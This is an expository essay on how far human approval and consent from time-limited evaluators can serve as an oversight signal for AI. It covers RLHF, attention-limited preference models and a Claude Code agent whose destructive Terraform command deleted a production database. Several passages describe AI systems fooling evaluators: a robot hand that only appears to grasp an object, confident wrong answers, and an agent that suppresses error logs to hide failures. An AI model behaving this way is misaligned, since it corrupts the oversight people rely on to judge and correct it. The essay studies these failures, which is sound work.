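# Consent and approval from boundedly rational evaluators as an oversight signal for AI systems

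## What approval and consent are asked to show

People oversee AI systems largely by responding to them. Paid annotators choose the better of two answers, users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, programmers approve the commands that an AI agent proposes to run, and some people accept the risks of using a system before it has done anything. Developers treat these responses as signs of whether the system, or something it did, is acceptable. An *oversight signal* is a human response used to train, correct, permit or stop an AI system. *Approval* here means any positive response to an output, action or plan. *Consent*, which is narrower, is a person's permission for something that affects them, and it is valid only under certain conditions. How much either one shows depends on the people giving it, who have limited time, attention, information and expertise.

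A recent accident illustrates the difficulty. On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud using Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left his state file on an old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create everything again. He stopped it and had the agent delete the duplicates. When some of them could not be deleted, the agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev's account of the accident, says this "looked logical" to him because Terraform had created the resources, so he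 let the command run. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive from the old computer and replaced the new state file with the one for his live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of student work, and its automatic snapshots. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls explicitly telling the agent to leave production alone. He still let through a command that broke his own standard of acceptability. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so he never clicked "approve" and assented only by watching and not objecting.

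### Bounded rationality

The classical economic model of choice assumes that people can put a value on every possible outcome, rank the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each option leads to, or at least the probabilities. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed modeling them as using procedures that fit the information and computing capacity they have. The term for this, *bounded rationality*, came two years later and means decision-making under limits of time, information, attention and computing power.

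Simon's example is a man selling his house. Offers arrive one after another, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He does not know the probabilities of later offers, so he cannot calculate the best possible threshold. Instead, he sets a price he finds acceptable, say $15,000, sells to the first buyer who exceeds it, and adjusts the price as he learns what offers come in. Looking for more information also takes time and effort, so he must decide when to stop. In 1956 Simon used the word "satisfice" for taking the first option that is good enough.

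An evaluator (any person whose response serves to judge an AI system) can also satisfice, looking for a sufficient reason to say yes and stopping when she has one. Grigorev had such a reason at eleven at night, and it was sound given what he believed about the state file. He could have checked further by generating a plan of the deletion and reading it, which he has since made his rule. Simon adds that the threshold for a satisfactory option tends to rise when such options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. If the same is true of people who judge AI outputs, their standard for a thumbs-up changes with the quality of what they have recently seen.

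Limited computing power constrains evaluators even when they can observe everything relevant. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal ways to play sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game; by searching only for clearly good positions, he cut the lines he examined to fewer than 100. In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, an AI safety researcher, also uses chess as an example. He says that a program that can search ten times as many continuations as its human opponent in effect sees facts that the opponent does not, though both look at the same board. Emmons offers this as a motivation for his work on hidden information, but says the work contains no precise result about bounded rationality.

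### Four evaluators

A paid annotator sees samples of a system's output, often two conversations side by side, and says which is better. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners. The annotator's answer has no consequences for her, but it goes into a dataset and shapes what the system later does to other people.

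An evaluator's answers shape the system's behaviour through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Casper and colleagues break into steps. Developers first collect human judgements of a model's outputs. They then fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those judgements so that it predicts how people would rate unrated outputs. (When people choose between two outputs, the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy comparison of two underlying values.) Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, typically with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Developers use this indirect method because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, and because nobody has to define "good" in advance.

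A user who rates an answer is in some ways better placed to judge it than the annotator, because she asked the question and knows what she wanted. But she may not know whether the answer is true, and she rates it in whatever time she can spare. Since rating is optional, users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Developers may use her rating to learn about the product or to train the model. Casper and colleagues warn that data that companies source freely from their users can be biased or even poisoned, meaning that someone has deliberately planted harmful examples.

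An action reviewer judges an action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. The reviewer sees the proposed action and must work out its consequences herself while the task waits. The action runs as soon as she approves it, and some effects are hard to undo.

Someone who accepts a risk sees at most a description of what might go wrong, not an output or a command. They may have plenty of time to decide, but their one answer covers many future events. Grigorev was in this position when he turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. The setting that does this has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. Grigorev's students, whose homework was in the database, had no part in the decision.

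### Evidence, target and permission

A positive response from any of these people can serve as *evidence*, as a *target* or as *permission*. As evidence, it is a reason to believe that an output or action meets some standard, and it can be mistaken. As a target, it is what training is designed to produce more of, and its value depends on the kind of system that results. As permission, it changes what someone may do. The agent has to wait until the reviewer approves and may then go ahead, even if the approval was unwise.

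The same response can do well in one of these roles and badly in another. Grigorev's assent worked as permission, since the agent acted within what he had allowed, and he says that the incident was his own fault. But his assent was worthless as evidence that the command would spare production. A panel of doctors, by contrast, might correctly judge that a patient would be better off if an AI system read her medical file. Their approval would be excellent evidence about her interests, but it would not give the system permission to open the file. Permission also depends on who gives it and whether that person understands and is free to refuse, among other conditions that an accurate judgment does not satisfy.

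Approval can be good evidence about a model's answers and still be a poor training target. Imagine raters who catch nine out of ten false answers in a sample from an ordinary model. Their approval is good evidence about that sample. However, a developer who trains a new model on their ratings rewards whatever the raters like, including the kind of false answer they miss. The new model may produce more of that kind, and the same raters, working just as carefully, will then approve a larger share of the false answers they see. Emmons makes the general point that RLHF maximises how good the human thinks the outcome is, which would not be a problem if this always equalled how good the outcome is.

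### When approval is evidence

For the evidential use there is a simple test. Take the probability that the evaluator approves when the thing is acceptable, and divide it by the probability that she approves when it is unacceptable:

P(approve given acceptable) / P(approve given unacceptable)

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that an evaluator approves something acceptable divided by the probability that she approves something unacceptable. Approval is evidence of acceptability only if this ratio exceeds 1. If the ratio is 1, she approves acceptable and unacceptable things equally often, so her approval provides no evidence either way. If it is below 1, approval is evidence against acceptability. Multiplying the odds that something was acceptable before she evaluated it by the ratio gives the odds after she approves it.

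Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are not. Two invented reviewers go through all of them.

| | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, out of 900 acceptable requests | 891 | 810 |
| Approves, out of 100 unacceptable requests | 90 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.1 | 9 |
| Unacceptable share of what gets through | 9.2% | 1.2% |

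Without review, 10% of the requests that ran would have been unacceptable. The hurried reviewer lowers this to 9.2%, which is hardly worth her time. The careful reviewer lowers it much further but also refuses 90 acceptable requests. The hurried reviewer's approval rate alone would not show that her refusals are useful, but 10 of the 19 requests she refuses are unacceptable, so a refusal from her is about as strong a warning as one from the careful reviewer.

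The overall approval rate doesn't show how well users distinguish harmless commands from harmful ones. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People clicking without reading could produce that rate, but so could flawless reviewers if 97% of the commands were harmless. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often users approve the harmful commands.

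The ratio depends on the evaluator, the standard used to define "acceptable", and what the unacceptable cases look like. A reviewer who catches every clumsy error may miss all the subtle ones, so a ratio measured on one system may not hold for the next.

### Which failures can developers repair?

In their July 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues separated several reasons an evaluator might approve something unacceptable, and asked whether developers could deal with each one within RLHF. They called a problem "tractable" if better RLHF methods could address it, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would require an approach other than RLHF.

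The survey classes careless mistakes, which come from limited time, attention or care, as tractable. Better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them, but the survey treats this as a marginal case because nobody can eliminate human error. It also classes *partial observability*, where the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused, as tractable. In its example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and annotators watched flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. The survey proposes giving evaluators all the information that the system has.

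Casper and colleagues classed two other causes as fundamental. First, some tasks are too hard for people to judge even with full information. The survey cites an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Second, people can be misled by an answer. The reward model learns from what people approve, which may differ from what is good, so training favours any output that exploits the difference, such as a wrong answer in a confident tone. Casper and colleagues thought that no improvement in the evaluators would fully eliminate this difference, especially when a system is being trained to find it.

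The weak point in this classification is its remedy for partial observability, which is to show the evaluator everything. That demands more of her attention, which is also limited. Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that it may be challenging to present the information comprehensibly and that an evaluator short of time can in effect be a partial observer of things in plain view. In 2023 evaluators typically judged chatbot conversations, but an agent that works for hours leaves a far longer record to check. Grigorev seems to have been able to see the state file being swapped, but he missed it while fetching the archive and following the clean-up. His mistake could be classed as carelessness or as partial observability, and it isn't obvious that the choice would change the remedy.

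### The case for asking people

There are nevertheless reasons beyond convenience to rely on human approval. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call human feedback critical for aligning AI systems to human values, and the argument for this is nearly definitional. If the question is whether a system acts in line with what people value, the answer has to come from people. An action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for thinking about it, is not in line with human values. No other source has an obvious claim to replace people, and the usual alternatives also depend on them. A written list of principles has authority because somebody endorsed it. An AI judge needs a standard of good judgement, which people have to supply or accept.

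The argument is much stronger for values than for facts. Whether a command will delete a database does not depend on anyone's preferences, and AI systems are now often the better judges of such questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested methods for combining human and AI judgements, the humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass their supervisors. Most real approvals involve both values and facts. A person who calls a summary good is saying that she likes this sort of summary and that it is accurate, but she is the authority only on what she likes.

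Even on values, the argument supports only a person's *deliberative value*, the value she would assign after processing all the relevant information. A busy evaluator's click is at best a rough measure of this. Some would therefore replace the click with a prediction of what people would conclude on reflection. If the prediction were accurate enough, an actual panel of evaluators would add little evidence, though people would still set the standard indirectly. A prediction cannot replace permission, however, because correctly predicting that someone would say yes does not mean she has said it.

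## How limited attention shapes ratings

Each choice an annotator makes between two outputs is one *label*. To turn labels into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the quality of outputs affects people's choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats mistakes as noise and does not account for people noticing some differences more easily than others.

### From values to choices

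The model gives each output a number, its *reward*. The probability that an evaluator prefers output 1 to output 0 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀)))

The *odds* of a preference are the probability that an evaluator chooses output 1 divided by the probability that she chooses output 0. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds equals r₁ − r₀, the difference between the two outputs' rewards. If the difference is 0, she is equally likely to choose either output. If it is 1, she chooses output 1 about 73% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95% of the time. Developers fit the model by finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can learn only the differences between rewards from labels, since adding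 ten to every reward changes no prediction.

One justification for this curve starts from bounded rationality. A perfect chooser always takes the best option, while a satisficing chooser falls short of it by some amount on average. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a satisficing chooser's picks average 1.5. She could reach that average by choosing the best and middle answers equally often, or by choosing the best three times out of four and the worst otherwise. Under the *principle of maximum entropy*, we assume the most spread-out probabilities that fit the known average, because any others would assume something we don't know. Here those probabilities are 61.6% for the best answer, 26.8% for the middle one and 11.6% for the worst.

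The same reasoning gives the general *Boltzmann-rational* choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). β is higher when the average shortfall is smaller. It is about 0.83 in the example, would be infinite for a perfect chooser, and is zero for someone who picks at random. With two options, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model with every difference in value multiplied by β.

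This derivation keeps only part of Simon's idea. His house seller accepts the first offer above his threshold, so the order of the offers matters, and an offer far above the threshold is no more likely to be accepted than one just above it. The Boltzmann rule ignores order and treats serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones. The second assumption is doubtful when people judge AI outputs, because the most important difference between two answers may be the hardest to see.

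### What an even split can mean

To allow for this, Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

log odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in deliberative value between the two outputs. The *attention multiplier* β scales the effect of Δ on her choice and can vary between comparisons. The *default* η is a pull, unrelated to Δ, towards one of the outputs, for instance because it comes first, is longer or sounds more confident.

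Liu and colleagues illustrate these terms with an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer. Someone who follows South African politics would see a large difference at once, so β would be high. Someone who doesn't could look up the answer or simply prefer the longer, more careful reply. The click would be the same, but if it reflected only that preference, it would come from η.

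Xing bases the formula on *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people decide how much to find out before they choose. The evaluator gains from choosing the better output, but her payoff falls by κ for each unit of information that her choice reflects. Her best strategy for a given body of evidence gives log odds of α + (difference in payoff)/κ. The attention multiplier is therefore 1/κ, which is low when the evidence is hard to get. The constant α depends on how often she chooses each option overall. If longer answers have usually been better in her experience, she leans towards the longer one before reading either. A low β or a strong default need not mean she is careless, since both can be the best use of limited time.

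Xing acknowledges that the theory does not fully support the formula. The theory describes what an evaluator does given particular evidence, but it does not determine the overall share of votes when the evidence varies. Xing therefore adopts the formula as a working assumption motivated by the theory.

Suppose there is no default. If two answers differ by 0.3 and are judged with β = 1, the log odds are 0.3 and the better answer gets 57% of the votes. If two answers differ by 3 and are judged with β = 0.1, the log odds and the vote split are the same. With β = 1, the better answer in this second pair would have won 95% of the votes. If β is zero, people split evenly however large the difference is. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard because *close* and the second kind hard because *hidden*. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model will conclude in both cases that the answers are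 almost equally good.

This confusion is serious when the hidden difference is a fluent but misleading claim, or a plan with a bad consequence that comes much later. The reward model gives the misleading answer nearly the same score as the honest one, so training does little to discourage it. A default can make this worse. If the misleading answer also sounds more confident, and this adds an η of −0.5 to the example, the log odds fall to −0.2 and the better answer loses with 45% of the votes.

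### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uniformly low attention does not harm the ranking, because it shrinks all differences by the same factor, but uneven attention can. Xing shows this with three outputs, A, B and C, whose deliberative values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, evaluators compare each pair equally often, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention multiplier | Observed log odds | Log odds after fitting |
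|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The majority correctly prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. But no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three log odds, so the fitted scores are a compromise among them. If A's score exceeds B's by ε and B's exceeds C's by 5ε, then A's must exceed C's by 6ε, whereas the difference implied by the votes is only ε.

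For small log odds, the best compromise minimises the sum of the squared errors. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. The fit then minimises

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The fitted model ranks B above A, although A is the best output and won both of its comparisons.

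At ε = 0.4, where Xing finds that the exact solution has the same order, 100 votes on each pair would split about 60 to 40 for A over B, 60 to 40 for A over C, and 88 to 12 for B over C. That gives A 120 votes in total and B 128. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model always ranks outputs by their total wins, so B comes first because it beat C by a wide margin.

Such a pattern could easily arise if A is a long and thorough answer, C is an equally long answer with an error in the middle, and B is a short answer that plainly contradicts the error. A reader who skims will notice the error when she compares C with B but miss it when she compares C with A. She will also tend to miss what makes A better than B.

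The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer chooses to collect. If evaluators saw B and C together less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, the same calculation would put A first, even with the same outputs and evaluators.

### Why more votes do not help

With enough votes, a developer can learn the log odds for a pair as precisely as she likes, but more votes on that pair won't let her separate the effects of value, attention and default. For example, log odds of 0.3 fit a difference in value of 0.3 with β = 1, or a difference of 3 with β = 0.1, if there is no default. They also fit a difference of −3 with β = 0.1 and a default of 0.6, in which case the winning output is much worse than the other.

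Comparing many outputs does not remove the ambiguity. Xing proves that for any set of values and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Even if all defaults are zero, any values that agree with the pairwise majorities will fit the votes if the multipliers can vary. A larger reward model doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because it learns from the same votes.

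Suppose now that the developer somehow knows β, and that there is no default. She only wants to know which of two outputs is better, given that their values differ by δ. If she accepts a probability of error of at most a, Xing shows that the number of independent labels she needs is at least

4(1 − 2a)² / (β²δ²)

For a = 0.05 and δ = 1, the numerator is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. The minimum is therefore 4 labels when β = 1 (3.24 rounded up) and 324 when β = 0.1. These are minimums, and a simple majority vote would need more: 11 labels when β = 1 and roughly 1,080 when β = 0.1. Either way, cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the number of labels required by about a hundred.

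This favours careful evaluation over large volumes of quick evaluation. If doubling the time per comparison also doubled β, each label would be worth four of the old ones but take only twice as long to collect. Whether more time raises β that much depends on the task, and no amount of time would help if the evaluator cannot detect the difference at all.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't recover the pair, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

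Grigorev let an agent run the command that deleted his database. He may have wanted the database gone and acted rationally, wanted nothing and acted from fixed habit, or been perfectly irrational, always doing the opposite of what serves his aims. All three explanations fit what he did, and versions of them would fit everything else he has ever done.

Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account, and they show that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both a person's wants and her planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity gives no way to distinguish a plausible reward function from its opposite. A sensible account has to specify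 her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes it longer than the absurd accounts, but they do not prove it.

Their solution is to add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Nobody thinks Grigorev wanted to lose his students' work, because hardly anyone would. Xing's model already makes one such assumption, that β is never negative, so a difference in value never pushes people towards the worse output. Without defaults, this is enough to trust the direction of every majority, though not its size. If attention is also equal across all pairs, the Bradley–Terry ranking is correct. A developer could instead include some comparisons whose correct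 answers she knows, measure attention on those, and assume it is similar on the rest.

The votes cannot show that any of these assumptions is true, but the assumptions aren't arbitrary, since people often agree on who has made a mistake. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and can change within one person. A subtle error in an AI output is also harder to agree on than a deleted database.

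### Looking for uneven attention in real votes

Uneven attention should produce a pattern in the votes that a developer can look for. In the three-output example, no scores could fit the votes because the log odds did not sum to zero around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. The *cyclic share* is the share of the variation in the log odds that no set of scores can explain. It is 0% when scores fit perfectly and 31% in the example.

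Xing computed this share for Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. The public dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing also simulated 2,000 datasets in which a Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these datasets, and fewer than one in a hundred of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

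So no single set of scores appears to account for these votes, but the misfit is tiny. A vote carries at most one bit of information, and the best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote. Xing attributes more than half of that loss to sampling noise. The evidence also weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models instead of dropping it.

The cycles could also arise without uneven attention, because the votes pool many people and many questions. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every voter is consistent and fully attentive. Xing accepts this possibility and claims only that the finding is consistent with uneven attention.

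The test can also miss the problem it is meant to detect. If people favour a model's confident style by the same amount in every comparison, the style adds to that model's score and creates no cycle. The votes could then have a cyclic share of zero even if people ranked style above substance.

To observe attention more directly, Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the size of the true difference and recorded each person's choices, response times and eye movements. For each person, Xing estimated how steeply the log odds rose with the true difference, which corresponds to β. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so for a difference of one step, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. By the bound above, the least sensitive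 person would have to give 36 times as many labels as the most sensitive to provide the same evidence.

People were more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer, much as they would be more likely to choose a default. At a given difference between the bars, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. But people may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so looking longer may not have caused the choice.

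Response times held information that the choices lacked. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits, which is still little. These results come from a perceptual task with an objective answer, not from people rating AI outputs. When people compare two long replies, their response time also depends on how long the replies take to read, regardless of how much they differ.

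### Recording response times

Xing nevertheless recommends recording how long annotators take, and suggests that this could help separate close comparisons from hidden ones. Such proposals are usually based on the *drift-diffusion model*, in which an evaluator accumulates noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. She reaches the threshold faster when she perceives a bigger difference between the options.

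Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use response times to measure how strong a preference is. They score each choice as +1 or −1, depending on the option chosen. With the drift-diffusion model's decision threshold set to 1, the difference in reward between the options equals the average score divided by the average response time. Response times add the most information when nearly everyone agrees. Reward differences of 2 and 3 produce majorities of 98.2% and 99.8%, which are hard to tell apart, but the average response takes about 31% less time for the larger difference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also reports that response times help particularly with strong preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that binary labels alone cannot always adapt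 a reward model to a new type of person, but that labels with response times can if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

The drift-diffusion model itself gives reason to doubt that response times could reveal differences an evaluator doesn't perceive. She accumulates no evidence from such a difference, so she is as slow as she would be with a true tie. Her speed, like her choice, depends on the value of the outputs and her attention to it only through their product.

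An evaluator in a hurry may stop at a lower threshold, which makes her quick answers look like strong preferences. If she stops at half the assumed threshold, the formula makes her preferences look twice as strong as they are. A method that gives more weight to fast answers could therefore give the most weight to people who barely read what they are rating.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing each person's response times only with their own. It ranks an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward differences for the faster ones. On simulated choices and response times, this method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data.

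Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times did not work as a measure of preference strength on real annotations from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts, with four judgements on every pair. They think this is probably because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which added to the recorded times. Asking workers directly whether a preference was slight or clear raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four workers instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points. However, this method requires several labels per pair, and workers who are all taken in by the same confident tone will agree completely.

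### Screening and paying evaluators

A developer can also try to choose more attentive evaluators. Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave participants a 20-question test of rationality and then had them judge twice whether GPT-4's answers to similar questions were correct. High scorers gave the same judgement both times in 92% of cases, compared with 45% for low scorers. High scorers disagreed with an expert's labels in 8% of cases, compared with 34% for low scorers.

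The study had only ten participants, and a single doctoral student wrote all the expert labels. The 45% is also strange, because someone who tossed a coin for each yes-or-no judgement would repeat an earlier answer half the time. Since the screening test and the task used the same sort of question, the study mostly shows that people who are good at such questions are also good at marking them. It gives little indication of whether the test would identify better judges of medical summaries or code.

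Developers can instead screen for agreement with themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The company generally turned down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This rule removes careless readers, but also careful ones with different values. That may be acceptable for questions of fact, but for questions of value it changes whose approval the labels record. The InstructGPT researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

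Another test doesn't require the developer to judge individual answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. In Xing's terms, this measures attention on comparisons where the sign of Δ is usually known. But a user who notices the gap between a strong and a weak model may still miss subtle differences between two strong ones.

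Raters paid per label are tempted to cut corners, and paying for effort is meant to counter this. One method is to mix in *golden questions*, whose answers the developer already knows, and tie pay to performance on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that error rates in preference data often exceed 20%, and that quality is hard to check because most comparisons have no established right answer.

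For such comparisons, economists have designed *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it as a way to elicit truthful judgements when nobody can verify them at the time. But annotators can agree without doing the work, and if they all pick the longer answer, they all get paid. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a payment scheme meant to reward both effort and honesty, but so far they only hope to prove that it has the properties they want.

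Even if a payment scheme worked, the developer would be unsure how much to spend on it, because the link between annotation quality and the trained model's performance is unclear (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). Payment also helps only when the problem is a lack of effort. It would probably have done little for the evaluators described in Casper and colleagues' survey who missed errors in summaries despite having unlimited time.

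### Weighting labels by estimated rationality

A developer who cannot prevent bad labels may still be able to give them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias affected the person's choice in each comparison. It then lowers the rationality parameter β for labels that seem biased, so that the reward model learns less from them.

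One example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The estimate used to weight a label depends on the answer chosen as well as on the puzzle, so a label from someone who avoids the error keeps its full weight.

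In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues simulated the labels instead of collecting them from annotators. They used about 29,000 test questions designed to trigger biases and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these labels. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, less than 2% of the time after training with the usual constant β, and 67.6% of the time after training with the adjusted weights. Assigning weights at random did not help, so the gain came from identifying the unreliable labels.

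That knowledge came partly from outside the labels. For each type of bias, Horter and colleagues checked the judging model against 20 examples with known answers and reversed its scores if they systematically pointed the wrong way. They also tuned the weighting on questions with known answers. Both steps rely on normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, which are easy to defend for a probability puzzle but much harder to defend when an annotator prefers a blunt answer to a tactful one. Horter and colleagues mention the risk of paternalism in letting a model overrule what people say they prefer.

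The benefit also depended heavily on how well the judging model detected each type of bias. Relative to constant β, the trained model's answers improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The method can therefore correct errors that people miss, but it does almost nothing if the judging model misses them too.

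## Ratings of outcomes the evaluator only partly sees

More time, better pay and stricter screening can help an evaluator notice what she is shown, but not what the developer never shows her. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web can give its answer a thumbs-up after seeing none of the pages it read. A programmer can do the same for an agent's work after seeing a log of it and few of the files the agent changed.

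*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results of training a system on such ratings. The evaluator in its model takes in everything she is shown and guesses the rest. Inattention, represented by a low attention multiplier, weakens the effect of a real difference between two outputs until she chooses almost at random. A wrong guess causes a different problem because it can make the worse output seem better to her, and the more careful she is, the more reliably she will then choose it.

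### From hidden events to a rating

An agent's work passes through a sequence of *states*, s, where a state is everything relevant about the computer at one step. Each sequence has a true value, its *return* G(s), which is the sum of the rewards of its states. The evaluator sees only an *observation*, o, such as a log, and several sequences may produce the same log. She therefore forms a *belief*, B(s | o), which gives the probability that sequence s lies behind log o. The value she sees in the log is the average return under that belief:

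perceived value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

When she compares two logs, she follows the Boltzmann rule, but with perceived values in place of true ones.

The developer fits a reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the model learns to give each sequence the perceived value of its log, G_obs(s). The true objective, J, is the average of G over the sequences produced by a *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions. It measures how well the agent does. The observed objective, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same sequences and measures how well the agent appears to do. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF selects a policy that maximises J_obs, given unlimited comparisons and provided each state always gives the evaluator the same observation. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem.

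The two objectives would coincide if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. She could then give correct feedback without seeing any log, by working out how well the agent does on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### A failure that looks better when hidden

In the paper's main example, an agent must install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The agent can also attempt CUDA with error messages suppressed, in which case a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

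Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA and hidden the failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. The evaluator thinks these are equally likely, so she values the log at −2. A failure that the agent logs openly has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and she values it correctly. She therefore rates the hidden failure above the open one, although its return is lower. With β = 1, she prefers the log with the hidden failure 88% of the time, compared with 27% if she had full information. Doubling β raises the 88% to 98%.

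| After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

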